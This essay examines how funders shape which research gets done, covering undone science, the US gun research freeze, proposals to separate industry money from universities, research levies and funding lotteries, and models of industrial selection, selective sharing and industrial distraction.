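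Documents can show how a question was kept from being asked. A draft call for proposals with sugar crossed out would be strong evidence, as would an email in which a researcher proposes dropping the topic before the sponsor sees it. The sugar industry's internal papers on tooth decay show that companies sometimes record why they prefer one line of research to another, though documents mostly record deliberate choices.

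A change of funder comes closest to an experiment. Lukes recommends watching what people do in "abnormal times", when the power over them weakens, and cites the reactions of Czechs in 1968. Smaller opportunities can be informative too. Indian castes that seemed to accept their low rank often took chances to rise, and many of the people whom others called Untouchable converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which promised equality. If the drinks company stopped funding a department, one could see whether its scientists began studying sugar. The test would be cleaner if the new money came with no topic attached, because scientists funded by a health charity that wanted studies of sugar might only be adapting to their new funder.

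Lukes admits that evidence of this kind is never conclusive, but it can count against the theory as well as for it. If comparable departments neglect sugar to the same degree whether or not they take the company's money, the money is probably not the reason. The same is true if the company openly invites proposals on sugar and promises an independent panel, but scientists with no other reason to fear the company submit none. The claim that funding has shaped what scientists want is harder to refute, because its defenders can always say that old habits take time to fade. They should therefore say beforehand how many years of continued neglect under unrestricted funding would change their mind.

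Suppose the nutritionist avoids studying sugar both because the company would dislike it and because her senior colleagues think the subject is beneath them, and either reason would have been enough. Lukes would allow that the company had exercised power over her, in what he calls the operative sense, although it made no difference to the outcome. That may be right as an account of power, but a reformer who removed the company's influence would still not get the trial.

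## Research that is never done because it is inconvenient

The term "undone science" covers only research that people outside powerful institutions have asked for and not got. It excludes, for example, a trial of giving up sugary drinks that was never run and that nobody asked for. David Hess, who studies science and social movements, was one of those who first discussed the idea in 2002. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010), which Hess co-wrote, applies the term to research that social movements or other civil society groups think could have broad benefits but that remains "unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored". *Undone science and social movements* (2015) classes it as a known unknown. That makes it easier to study than most non-decisions, because an investigator can find out who asked for the research and what happened next.

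### Why some gaps are systematic

Hess argues that gaps in research tend to follow a pattern, whereas limited time and money alone should leave them more or less anywhere. In his account, elites set the priorities for public as well as private money, and research has become so complex and expensive that few people can do it without that money. Knowledge therefore tends to follow the interests and assumptions of privileged groups. In a 2016 book he called the result "a structured absence that emerges from relations of inequality", a phrase that Raza quotes in *Science as Social Struggle*, a review of the book.

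This is only a tendency, as Frickel and colleagues stress. Funders differ, elites disagree among themselves, and some studies need no grant. But scientists who do the missing work may lose standing among their colleagues.

Outside groups often notice a gap first because they need the answer. People who live beside a refinery and suspect that its fumes are making them ill will look for a study and find none. A toxicologist with several other fundable questions has no reason to look. The literature may not even seem thin because, according to *Symposium*, a paper on ignorance in reproductive medicine, industry has often paid for a much larger body of research supporting a product's safety.

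### Four gaps and what caused them

In one of four studies that Frickel and colleagues bring together, Jeff Howard examined a dispute over chlorine around the Great Lakes. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, which advises the United States and Canada, wanted industry to give up most major uses of chlorine, because chlorinated chemicals such as DDT and PCBs had done so much damage. The missing research was a systematic search for alternatives. Regulators restricted each chemical only after it was shown to be harmful, so companies had little reason to look for substitutes. Companies had also spent a century developing chlorine products, while few chemists and little money went into the alternatives. One informant at the commission, who opposed its proposal, still saw no reason why society could not live without chlorine, but added, "We're kind of, in a way,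 captives of our past." Industry's research spending and the regulators' burden of proof therefore both helped prevent the search for alternatives.

Gwen Ottinger volunteered with two groups that helped people living next to refineries and chemical plants in California and Louisiana. The residents wanted to know what they were breathing when a plant flared or had an accident, and how it affected their health. Regulators who wanted a broad picture of air quality took a 24-hour sample every sixth day, and Louisiana's standards used averages over eight hours or a year, so short peaks largely disappeared. In Ottinger's account, this way of measuring was the main obstacle to answering the residents' questions, which could go unanswered without any funder rejecting a study.

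Sahra Gibbon studied a British breast cancer charity that raised money for genetics research. A small part of the breast cancer movement wanted research on environmental causes of the disease, but most of the women who raised money for the charity thought scientists should choose the topics. One told Gibbon that she didn't think laypeople could make "a significant contribution to what we should study". The charity did help cause the gap in research on environmental causes, but it was funded by public donations and had no product to protect.

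In her interviews on forbidden knowledge, Joanna Kempner found research gaps that activists and lay groups had helped to create. Some alcohol researchers, for example, wanted to run trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, but held back because supporters of lifelong abstinence considered the idea taboo. The main obstacle was public hostility rather than a funder.

Funders' choices therefore explain much of the breast cancer case, part of the chlorine case and little of the other two. A new funder might have paid for studies of pollution and breast cancer, but would not have changed Louisiana's averages or calmed the opponents of controlled drinking. Four exploratory cases, three of them about health and the environment, cannot show how often funders are to blame for research not being done.

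### A test for undone science

The 2010 definition relies heavily on what civil society groups say is missing, so it can take in questions that are impossible to answer or unlikely to repay the effort. A stricter test would require four things:

1. Somebody with a stake in the answer has asked the question.
2. Researchers could answer it with known methods and at a realistic cost.
3. Funders pay for comparable questions.
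4. A powerful party stands to lose by the answer.

The second condition excludes questions that are merely hard or too expensive. The third helps exclude unpromising ones, because funders who avoid a question because it is unpromising should also avoid other unpromising questions. The third condition is difficult to apply in a young field such as AI safety, which has few settled comparisons. The fourth establishes only a motive, so a critic still needs evidence that the powerful party acted on it, or that others feared it would.

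Researchers in the United States were discouraged from studying gun injuries, even though they were able to do the work and people with a stake in it spoke up. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The National Rifle Association had lobbied for the clause, and Congress also cut the agency's budget by exactly the amount it had been spending on firearm injuries, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*. The clause did not forbid research, but officials and researchers were no longer sure what they could study. Researchers had already shown that they could do such work, because evidence linking gun ownership to harm had prompted the clause, as Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues note in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After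 Congressional Action*. After the public outcry over the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama told federal agencies to study the causes and prevention of gun violence.

Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*, used death rates to predict federal research funding for each of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States. On that basis, gun violence research would have received about $1.4 billion between 2004 and 2015. It received $22 million, or 1.6 per cent of that. Critics objected to the comparison with sepsis (The Trace, 2017), but gun violence also received less than road accidents and poisoning. The timing also fits, since *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found a decade-long fall in publications that began around the turn of the century.

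The fourth condition is needed because underfunding alone does not show that anyone found a question inconvenient. In the same figures, research on falls received even less money relative to deaths than research on guns, and it is hard to think of a lobby that would be hurt by it.

The chlorine dispute is a doubtful example. Supporters of the phase-out said that nobody had systematically tested chlorinated chemicals for safety. Regulators did pay for tests of individual substances, and the chemical industry stood to lose from the results. But there were tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of industrial substances, by-products and breakdown products to test, and the supporters themselves thought testing them all was impossible. Frickel and colleagues call this "undoable science". They warn that demanding more testing can even help the industry, because it supports a system that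 leaves each chemical in use until someone proves it harmful. The supporters wanted to restrict the whole class of chemicals, so their claim that testing was impossible deserves some scrutiny. If they were right, though, systematic testing doesn't count as research left undone because it was inconvenient, since it couldn't have been done anyway. The search for alternatives to chlorine is a better example, because it was technically feasible.

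### Advocates' favourite topics and justified ignorance

Any campaigner can describe a favoured topic as undone science, and one of Hess's definitions makes this easier. In *Undone Science and Smart Cities*, an article on American opposition to wireless electricity meters, he writes that undone science arises when people mobilise in the public interest and find little or no research "that could have been used to support their concerns". By this definition, research on the meters could count as undone even if ten sound studies had found them harmless. A better test would be whether anyone has studied the question, whatever they found.

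Frickel and colleagues have a partial reply. They treat calling a topic undone science as part of a struggle over research agendas, and accept that established researchers may see the same topic as "negative knowledge", meaning knowledge that is dangerous or not worth pursuing. Movements also disagree internally, as the breast cancer case showed. This account describes the dispute fairly, but a funder cannot use it to decide who is right.

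Researchers can also look for neglected questions without relying on one group of campaigners. *Improving fitness* (2017) compared the topics of scientific publications on obesity with questions raised in the European Parliament. Scientists seemed to partly ignore the economics of prevention, though some research did correspond to the questions about food advertising. The comparison is limited because politicians and scientists use different words for the same things, and parliamentary questions capture only some of what society needs.

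Frickel and colleagues accept another objection, that people are sometimes right to remain ignorant. They cite the Nuremberg Code's limits on human experiments and the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists called for a moratorium on some genetic engineering. They were troubled that the scientists in Kempner's study gave up work privately, often without public discussion and out of fear. At Asilomar, scientists gave their reasons openly, so others could dispute them and later change the decision.

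Raza criticizes Hess from the other direction, for treating capitalism as a background condition and having no theory of how to replace it. If capitalism is the real problem, a better mix of funders would still leave much unprofitable research undone.

### Kinds of gap, and attempts to count them

Hess's 2016 typology sorts movements rather than missing studies. Some oppose an industry's hazards, some promote alternative technologies, some want more democratic organisations, and some want fairer access to goods, including research on neglected diseases. A movement's goal affects what resistance it can expect. The owner of a chemical plant may fear the evidence that the plant's opponents are looking for, but a company might be glad to sell the treatment that patients with a rare disease want. Research on rare diseases therefore fits the 2010 definition but usually fails the test's fourth condition.

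Newer work also distinguishes research that nobody does from research that the official figures miss. The NIH uses software to sort its grants into spending categories based on their titles, abstracts and other text. In 2025 its staff guidance called for removing language about diversity, equity and inclusion from grants that did not support such activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed continuing projects in the category for racial and ethnic minority health. Of those with unchanged summaries, 99.4 per cent stayed in the category, compared with only 15.7 per cent of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population, although their funding continued.

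Xie and colleagues call this "uncounted science". Anyone who relied on the published totals could mistake some of it for undone science. However, in 49 of 70 cases that reviewers compared, the edits went beyond single words and recast the project's stated aims, so we can't tell from the documents whether the research itself changed. Stark and Shah's gun figures came from a database that uses the same classification system. If applicants had avoided the word "gun", the true shortfall would have been smaller than it looked.

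Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, counted grants after Congress had begun paying for gun research again. Five federal agencies awarded about $54 million a year from 2020 to 2022. That yearly figure is more than twice the total Stark and Shah had found for the whole of 2004 to 2015, though the two counts used different methods. The National Institute of Justice had kept funding gun research throughout the freeze, but it was not a substitute for the health agencies on suicide, which was the subject of only 7 per cent of the studies it supported, against 57 per cent of theirs.

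### How people closed some gaps, and what it cost

Residents near the refineries began collecting their own data. In 1994 an engineering firm designed a cheap sampler, known as a bucket, that captures air over a few minutes. The residents had their samples analysed by the method regulators used, which gave the results some credibility. After they found high concentrations of toxic chemicals in Norco, Louisiana, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme there.

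Experts rejected comparisons between the few minutes of air that volunteers had sampled in their own time and a standard set for longer periods. They were right that one bad sample cannot show that the air breached an annual average. But Shell's programme also measured long-term averages, so it could not show the peaks that had worried the residents.

Patient groups achieved more for rare diseases, which the European Union defines as those affecting fewer than one person in 2,000. About 7,000 such diseases together affect 6 to 8 per cent of Europeans at some point in their lives. Patients raised money, worked closely with scientists and lobbied politicians, and European research programmes have included rare diseases in their funding calls since 1994. It probably helped that policymakers also hoped new drugs would bring economic growth. Grouping these diseases under one label gave patients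 political weight, but it did not determine which of them scientists would study. Rushforth, Yegros-Yegros and colleagues (2018), in *How does 'undone science' get funded?*, tried to trace who paid for the research by reading the acknowledgements in papers from four countries. Their provisional count put charities and public research councils in the same category, so it cannot show how much patients' own organisations paid.

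Some universities run "science shops", which do research at the request of community groups. According to *Science Shops as key intermediary structures*, they began in the Netherlands in the 1970s, and students there worked for free, supervised by senior researchers. Relying on unpaid students suits a small survey better than a long clinical trial.

The long freeze in gun research funding left data that *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* describes, quoting an earlier assessment, as "disordered and highly segmented". The CDC and NIH awarded more than $150 million between 2020 and 2022, but Lin and colleagues call this renewed support precarious and cite recent proposals to end it. *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations* questions whether money alone will enlarge the field, because it also needs established researchers to train new ones.

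## The case for taking the choice of topics away from interested funders

If a company pays only for questions whose answers are unlikely to hurt it, one remedy is to stop letting it choose the questions. Arthur Schafer, who directed an ethics centre at the University of Manitoba, went further. In *Biomedical conflicts of interest* (2004), he defended the "sequestration thesis", which holds that universities should give up corporate sponsorship of medical research altogether. He argued against reformers who would keep the money and manage the risks with better rules.

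### Gratitude and dependence

Schafer had made the argument a year earlier in the bulletin of the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT). A medical researcher whose career depends on drug-company grants wants to keep the company happy, and the researcher's university may be hoping that the same company will pay for buildings and equipment. Both have reasons to please the company without being told to, and a contract that protects one trial doesn't remove the university's hope of getting a new building.

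One of Schafer's main examples was Nancy Olivieri, who found possible serious harms in a drug she was testing at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. When she tried to warn her patients, the manufacturer threatened legal action. Neither the hospital nor the University of Toronto supported her effectively, and the public later learned that the manufacturer had promised the university $20 million and the hospital millions more. Schafer did not claim to know that the promised gifts explained their conduct, but no clause in Olivieri's contract could have removed the university's reason to avoid a quarrel with a donor.

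Schafer also cited a 1998 study by Stelfox and colleagues of articles on calcium-channel blockers, a class of blood-pressure drugs. Ninety-six per cent of authors who defended the drugs' safety had financial ties to the manufacturers, compared with 60 per cent of neutral authors and 37 per cent of critics. Authors with ties to competing manufacturers were also less critical than authors with no industry ties. If money caused these differences, it created goodwill towards the industry in general, which a contract with one sponsor could hardly prevent. Schafer acknowledged that the study could not show whether the money or the opinions came first.

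Some of Schafer's other evidence supports a weaker conclusion. An article on the arthritis drug Celebrex reported six months of favourable results, although the full year's data did not support the claim that the drug was safer than its competitors. Rules on access to data can deal with this kind of selective reporting. Schafer answered that universities were routinely ignoring such rules, according to a 2002 survey, because they were competing so hard for industry's money. This is a good reason not to leave enforcement to universities, but a regulator could enforce the same rules without banning sponsorship. Schafer's case is stronger where there is no act to forbid, as when a researcher hopes for another grant.

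Schafer compared researchers to judges. Nobody would let a judge take money from a litigant, even with full disclosure. The comparison works well for payment but less well for the choice of topics, since litigants choose which disputes to bring to court. A researcher on a public salary could likewise owe a company nothing and still study only the questions the company brought in.

Jonathan Marks, a lawyer and bioethicist at Pennsylvania State University, extended the argument from universities to governments and health charities in *The Perils of Partnership* (2019). He once acted as Olivieri's lawyer in a related European case. He expects companies to seek as much influence as the law allows, so he holds public bodies responsible for keeping their distance. The law already limits dealings between branches of government and between competing firms. Marks wants similar limits on dealings between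 governments and companies, with separation as the norm. Disclosure alone would not achieve this, just as firms cannot make price-fixing legal by announcing it.

*Opioid crisis shows partnering with industry can be bad for public health* (Marks, 2019) argues that partnerships distort the agendas of entire fields. When Marks made a similar case in a lecture, someone in the audience called out, "Show me the bodies!" He replied that it is not always possible to prove harm in that way, but later pointed to opioids. Between 2012 and 2017, five manufacturers gave nearly $9 million to 14 patient groups and medical societies. Many of these groups issued guidelines that played down the risk of addiction. When the CDC proposed limits on opioid prescribing in 2016, organisations with industry funding were more likely to object.

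The companies may have chosen groups that already agreed with them, and guidelines and lobbying are not research topics. Another of Marks's examples is closer to the choice of topics. In 2017 the NIH asked drug companies for guidance on a research partnership to address the opioid crisis. Its director promised transparency and said the agency would take no cash from them. Marks thought the arrangement could still create a sense of mutual obligation and lead to the neglect of pain remedies other than drugs. This was a prediction rather than a finding, but a ban on payments would not remove the danger, because people who plan pain research with drug companies are likely to spend much of their time talking about drugs.

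### Who writes the list of topics?

Schafer proposed two ways to keep industry's money without its influence. In the first, a company that wanted to sell a new drug would pay an independent institute for the trial, and the institute would design it and assign it to university researchers. The company could no longer pick a weak comparison drug or a friendly investigator. But it would still decide which drug to test, and nobody would have to pay for a trial of exercise or of a drug whose patent had expired. His second proposal was a special tax on companies that profit from university science, with the government distributing the proceeds. Only the tax would stop companies from choosing the topics. It might also make researchers feel less grateful to the companies, since people seldom feel indebted to a company for paying its taxes.

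The Health Effects Institute in Boston is an older compromise. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry founded it in 1980 to study how exhaust fumes and other air pollution affect health. By 1986, 24 car and engine manufacturers were sharing the cost with the EPA, according to *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. The institute still tries to raise similar amounts from government and industry.

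The Health Effects Institute took about two years to write its current list of topics, according to its *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025). Staff collected ideas in 2023 and consulted the institute's committees, board and sponsors, as well as outside experts. They presented a draft at a conference in April 2024, and the board approved a revised version in March 2025. The criteria included whether a topic mattered for public health and whether other organisations were already studying it. Committees of scientists with no affiliation to the sponsors set the final priorities, write the calls and select the studies. Sponsors often suggest topics and comment on draft calls, but take no part in selecting or overseeing studies or in reviewing the results.

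The sponsors have a good deal of influence over the people who write the list, though they do not write it themselves. They approve the members of the board, which appoints the scientists. Every five years they also decide, based on the plan, whether to renew their funding. A committee that expected the car companies to dislike a topic could therefore leave it out without anyone having objected to the topic, which is another example of Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions.

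The institute has nevertheless studied many questions that could cost its sponsors money. Between April 2020 and March 2025 it started 48 studies, including two on particles from sources such as brakes and tyres. Ten others examined people's exposure to pollution and noise from oil and gas production, in a programme that the oil and gas industry helps to fund. An expert panel reviewed more than 350 studies of traffic pollution and judged the evidence linking it to several health problems strong enough to call it an important public health concern. The EPA cited 38 of the institute's reports in its most recent scientific assessments of four major kinds of pollutant.

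This is probably easier with two sponsors whose interests conflict. The EPA needs evidence for its air quality standards, and manufacturers who expect regulation anyway have some reason to want studies that both sides will accept. But conflicting interests don't protect a question that both sponsors would rather avoid. A list of studies is also weak evidence that the arrangement changed scientists' topics, because it doesn't show what they would have studied without the institute.

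A law passed in 2003 requires drug companies in Italy to give the Italian medicines agency, AIFA, 5 per cent of what they spend each year on promotion to doctors. In the early years this raised tens of millions of euros annually, part of it for research and part for supplying drugs to patients with rare diseases. AIFA, rather than the companies, chose the themes of its calls for research proposals, which included drugs for rare diseases, comparisons between existing treatments, and how doctors use medicines in practice.

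One AIFA-funded trial, ShortHER, tested whether women with early breast cancer could take the drug trastuzumab for nine weeks instead of the usual year. A manufacturer has little reason to pay for a study that might cut sales of its drug so sharply. The trial enrolled more than 1,200 women and failed to establish that nine weeks was as good as a year. That result did not hurt the manufacturer, but the company could not have known it beforehand. ShortHER shows that a levy can fund research that might reduce a company's sales, though one trial cannot show how far the levy changed Italian research as a whole.

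Britain introduced a compulsory levy on gambling companies in April 2025. Before then, companies had to contribute to research, prevention and treatment, but they chose how much to give and which approved organisation got it. They now pay between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of their gross gambling yield, roughly what customers stake minus what they win back. The government expected this to raise about £100 million a year and set aside 20 per cent for research. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, runs the research programme, so a company that dislikes one year's questions cannot withhold the next year's money. It is too early to compare the topics studied under the levy with those studied under the voluntary system.

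### What a lottery can and cannot change

Even when a public body writes the list, reviewers may prefer familiar ideas or proposals from people they know. Some funders now use partial lotteries to limit this. Suppose a health agency has money for 20 studies of obesity:

1. The agency publishes a call that sets out the subject, the budget and who may apply.
2. Researchers send in 200 proposals, and staff remove any that break the rules.
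3. Reviewers decide which of the rest are good enough to fund, and 80 pass.
4. The agency draws 20 of the 80 at random.

Each proposal that passes has a one in four chance of being funded. Some funders pay for the best few proposals outright and draw lots only among those that reviewers find hard to rank.

The draw stops reviewers' preferences from deciding which of the 80 proposals are funded. A nutritionist who has annoyed a senior colleague has the same chance as everyone else once her proposal passes, which may make her less afraid of causing offence. But the colleague can still mark her proposal as not good enough to enter the draw. The draw also gives no extra weight to neglected questions. If two of the 80 proposals are trials of giving up sugary drinks, the chance that the agency funds at least one of them is about 44 per cent. If the call invites only studies of exercise, such trials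 can't enter the draw and have no chance of being funded.

A lottery therefore does most to take the choice of topic away from funders when the call leaves the topic open. The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses one for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for unconventional ideas in any area of health. The British Academy began using partial lotteries in 2022 for small grants across the humanities and social sciences. Applicants to such schemes can propose questions that no official had thought of, though a nutritionist who has spent ten years studying exercise may well propose to study it again.

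### Governments also steer research

Hymie Rubenstein, an anthropologist at Schafer's own university, replied that Schafer wrongly assumed the state knows best, does best and has the public interest at heart. He pointed to Canadian scandals over public spending, tainted blood and contaminated water, and asked how many lifesaving drugs the Soviet Union had invented. The Soviet comparison is unfair, because Schafer would have let companies go on developing and selling drugs. The rest of the objection is harder to dismiss, because governments also influence what gets studied. When Congress made federal officials wary of gun research, the field shrank for years without any action by companies. Researchers also reword their applications to please governments.

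The Health Effects Institute depends on a government too. The EPA gave it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). A grant that began in September 2025 provides $15 million over five years and should support 20 to 40 studies, according to HigherGov, which publishes records of government grants. The grant's listed goals include clean air, but also restoring "American energy dominance" and bringing back jobs in the car industry. A committee that hopes for another EPA grant in 2030 has reason to keep these goals in mind when it chooses topics, although officials may attach such goals to many grants without changing any study.

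Companies can also influence how public money is used before it reaches researchers. *Beyond Disclosure* (Marks, 2021) cites a history of the sugar industry's influence on the scientific agenda of a federal tooth decay programme in 1971. The government paid for that programme, so anyone who checked only the source of the money would have called it independent. Marks would see this as a reason to keep officials further from industry. But officials who never speak to companies may know less about new products, and would need to learn about them from someone else.

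Agencies that keep companies out can still have an interest in what the research finds. AIFA decides which medicines may be sold in Italy and negotiates their prices, so it has good reason to fund comparisons that might save money and less reason to look for mistakes in its own approvals. The British government wants to reduce harm from gambling but also collects tax on gambling.

Public funding still differs from commercial funding despite these problems. A soft-drink company has the same interest in sugar research every year, whereas a new government may reverse its predecessor's priorities, and voters and legislators can at least demand to see a public agency's list of topics. But a government can do more damage than most companies if it pays for nearly all the research in a field. A levy is safer if scientists outside the ministry write the calls for proposals, serve fixed terms and publish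 the topics they rejected, and if researchers can also apply elsewhere. These safeguards would not have protected gun research from a Congress determined to cut its funding.

### What happens to the amount of research

Refusing money from interested funders can mean less research if nobody replaces it. American industry spent about twice as much as the NIH on biomedical research in 2003, so the NIH would have had to triple its budget to replace all of that money. Schafer's ban would have cost less, because it applied to universities, and companies do much of their research themselves. But if companies moved their university trials to private contractors, the amount of research might hardly fall while the public lost whatever protection academic researchers had provided.

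The loss would also vary between universities. WUSF (2005) reported that Washington University's medical centre ranked second in federal health funding but got only 1.9 per cent of its budget from drug makers and other health companies. It could have refused that money without much trouble, unlike a department that depends on company grants. A field such as AI safety would face the same difficulty as that department if public money could not replace the funding it refused.

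Schafer thought public funding might save money overall, because doctors would stop prescribing expensive drugs that worked no better than old ones. He gave no estimate. The savings would go mainly to patients, insurers and health services, and might take years to appear, while a research council would need its larger budget at once. A government could move money from health services to the council, but would have to do so before anyone knew the size of the savings.

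Stossel's objection that restrictions hold back new treatments also applies to a ban. *The influence of stakeholder interests on safety outcome reporting in psychedelic research* accepts that sequestration may remove the effects of conflicts of interest but, for much the same reason, doubts that it is the ideal solution. The objection is strong against a complete ban but much weaker against a levy, because a company that pays a modest levy can still run its own trials.

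A compulsory levy therefore avoids much of the loss of funding that comes from refusing companies' money. It can still raise less than planned, since drug companies that cut their promotion also cut their payments to AIFA. Sums such as £20 million a year for gambling research, or $15 million over five years for air pollution research, can support a few dozen studies on questions that companies would rather avoid, but they could not replace what the drug industry spends on trials.

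## How choosing whom to fund can bias a field of honest researchers

A company can shift a whole field's conclusions without influencing any individual researcher if it funds only those whose methods already tend to favour its product. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner called this industrial selection in "Experimentation by Industrial Selection" (2017), where they simulated a community of scientists who all honestly reported their findings. If they are right, rules against pressuring researchers will not prevent this bias, because it requires neither pressure nor self-censorship.

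### The heart drugs

Their historical example was a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Some researchers believed that suppressing the irregularities would help prevent heart attacks, while others were sceptical. As Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) recount in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, neither group did anything unethical, but drug companies could easily choose to fund the researchers who were more likely to produce a marketable medicine. Companies paid for studies that measured heartbeats, which found the drugs highly successful, and not for studies that counted deaths, according to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018).

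A public agency, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), sponsored the trial that exposed the danger, according to the registry entry for NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. It compared two of the drugs with a placebo in people who had survived a heart attack. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo, Journal Watch (1991) reported. Drug-company data on more than 3,000 earlier patients had shown no sign of this danger, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990). The earlier studies were right about the drugs' effect on heartbeats. But even though the trial gave the drugs only to patients whose irregular heartbeats they had suppressed, those patients died at a higher rate than patients on the placebo.

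### Holman and Bruner's simulation

In the simulation Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto describe, 20 scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments. One works 50 per cent of the time and the other 45 per cent, but the scientists don't know which is better. They each use the treatment that looks more promising, then revise that opinion based on their own results and their colleagues'.

Holman and Bruner added three features to this older model. First, scientists use different methods, so two who test the same treatment can tend to get different success rates. The model draws each scientist's rate from a normal distribution around the true one, and a wider distribution represents a field with more varied methods. Second, a sponsor funds every scientist whose method favours its product by more than a set threshold, and the money makes those scientists more productive. Third, scientists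 leave the field and new ones enter. Productivity matters because, as Weatherall and colleagues explain, well-funded scientists publish more and train more students, who go on to produce similar results. Smaldino and McElreath's 2016 model, summarised in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), showed something similar without any sponsor: rewarding publication was enough to spread weaker methods without deliberate misconduct.

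Even modest funding moved the scientists in Holman and Bruner's model away from agreeing on the better treatment, and the effect grew as their methods became more varied. This is a problem for philosophers of science who recommend diversity as a protection against bias. A sponsor can favour some methods over others only if researchers use different ones. If every heart researcher had counted deaths, the drug companies could not have favoured those who used other measures.

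Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto objected that the sponsor in this model knows each scientist's tendencies in advance, which no real company could. In their own simulation of 100 scientists, the sponsor starts without this knowledge and learns only from the results of scientists it has funded. They expected this to weaken the effect, but the sponsor could still prevent the scientists from agreeing on the truth. When methods varied enough, it could even lead them to agree on the opposite.

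### Three generations of heart researchers

Suppose a field has 100 posts. Half the researchers judge heart drugs by patients' heartbeats, and half by how many patients die. Each normally trains one successor, who uses the same method. A drug company then starts paying the heartbeat researchers, who can now train 1.5 successors each, and all the successors compete for the 100 posts on equal terms.

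In the first generation, 50 people who count deaths compete with 75 who measure heartbeats, so the death counters get 40 per cent of the posts. After *g* generations their share is 1/(1 + 1.5^*g*), or about 23 per cent after three. If 80 per cent of heartbeat studies favour the drug and 20 per cent of death studies do, the proportion of favourable studies rises from 50 to 66 per cent over those three generations, even though nobody has changed method or altered a study.

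An independent funder can stop this or make it worse, depending on how it chooses whom to fund. The table shows the death counters' share of posts under four arrangements.

| Who pays | Start | 1st generation | 2nd generation | 3rd generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company only | 50% | 40% | 31% | 23% |
| Company, plus equal support for death counters | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Company, plus a lottery that lets everyone train an extra half a successor on average | 50% | 43% | 36% | 30% |
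| Company, plus grants for high output that let heartbeat researchers train a fifth more | 50% | 36% | 24% | 15% |

The bottom row illustrates one of Holman and Bruner's less obvious findings, that an independent agency funding scientists on merit strengthened the sponsor's influence, because the sponsor's money had already made the scientists it favoured more productive. A lottery avoids this mistake but does not remove the sponsor's own funding. In Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's simulation, a funder that chose at random hindered the sponsor's influence but did not always overcome it.

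If the independent funder starts matching the company's support only after the third generation, the researchers who count deaths stay at 23 per cent of the field. To get back to half in another three generations, they would each have to train 2.25 successors, 1.5 times as many as the company-funded researchers.

The example assumes a fixed number of posts. If the company's money had created new posts, all 50 researchers who count deaths would still be there after three generations, alongside about 169 who study heartbeat. A defender of industry funding could fairly say that the money had added research without displacing any. Patients would then be at risk only if doctors and regulators were swayed by the number of favourable studies without asking what those studies measured.

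### Choosing which studies people hear about

A company can exploit differences between studies without funding any research. In 1954 the tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing.

In one model, scientists compare an established treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often. They revise their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Policymakers do no research and initially give the new treatment, on average, a 25 per cent chance of being better. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results that happen to make the new treatment look worse.

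On average, a policymaker's confidence in the new treatment changes each round according to

*B*(*t*+1) = *Y*ₛ × *Y*ₚ × *B*(*t*)

where *B* is the confidence, *Y*ₛ is the effect of the scientists and *Y*ₚ that of the propagandist. *Y*ₛ is always greater than 1 and *Y*ₚ always less. If their product is below 1, confidence falls, and the longer the scientists take to agree, the further it falls. In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

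Small studies help the propagandist most. If the new treatment works 55 per cent of the time, about 26 per cent of studies with ten patients will find that it failed in most patients. With 100 patients the figure is about 13 per cent, and with 1,000 it is less than 0.1 per cent. More scientists can make things worse, because they produce more misleading results for the propagandist to use while each policymaker still listens to the same few people. Weatherall and colleagues therefore suggest that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones. They also point out that industrial selection and selective sharing reinforce each other, since a company that funds methods that favour its product will later have more favourable results to share.

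### Sound research on another cause

Industrial distraction means funding or publicising sound research on other causes of a harm to draw attention away from the sponsor's product. Coca-Cola's support for research on exercise is the best-known recent case. The tobacco industry earlier supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work gave cigarette makers something else to blame for the disease.

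O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, explain why this can affect even a perfectly rational reader. They treat sugary drinks and inactivity as independent possible causes of a rise in obesity. The chance of a rise is 10 per cent if neither is a cause, 80 per cent if one is and 90 per cent if both are. A reader begins by thinking it 60 per cent likely that sugary drinks are a cause and 40 per cent likely that inactivity is. On learning that obesity has risen, the reader should raise these figures to 77 and 52 per cent. If research then proves that inactivity is a cause, the figure for sugary drinks should drop to 63 per cent, because inactivity already helps to explain the rise.

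The rise in obesity made the reader think sugar a more likely cause, and the research on exercise then cancelled most of that increase. The reader has made no mistake, and still thinks sugar slightly more likely to be a cause than at the start. A good study of sugar could restore the lost suspicion, so the harm comes from the lack of such a study. The calculation also assumes, as O'Connor and Freeborn acknowledge, that the two causes are independent, but people who drink a lot of soda may also exercise less.

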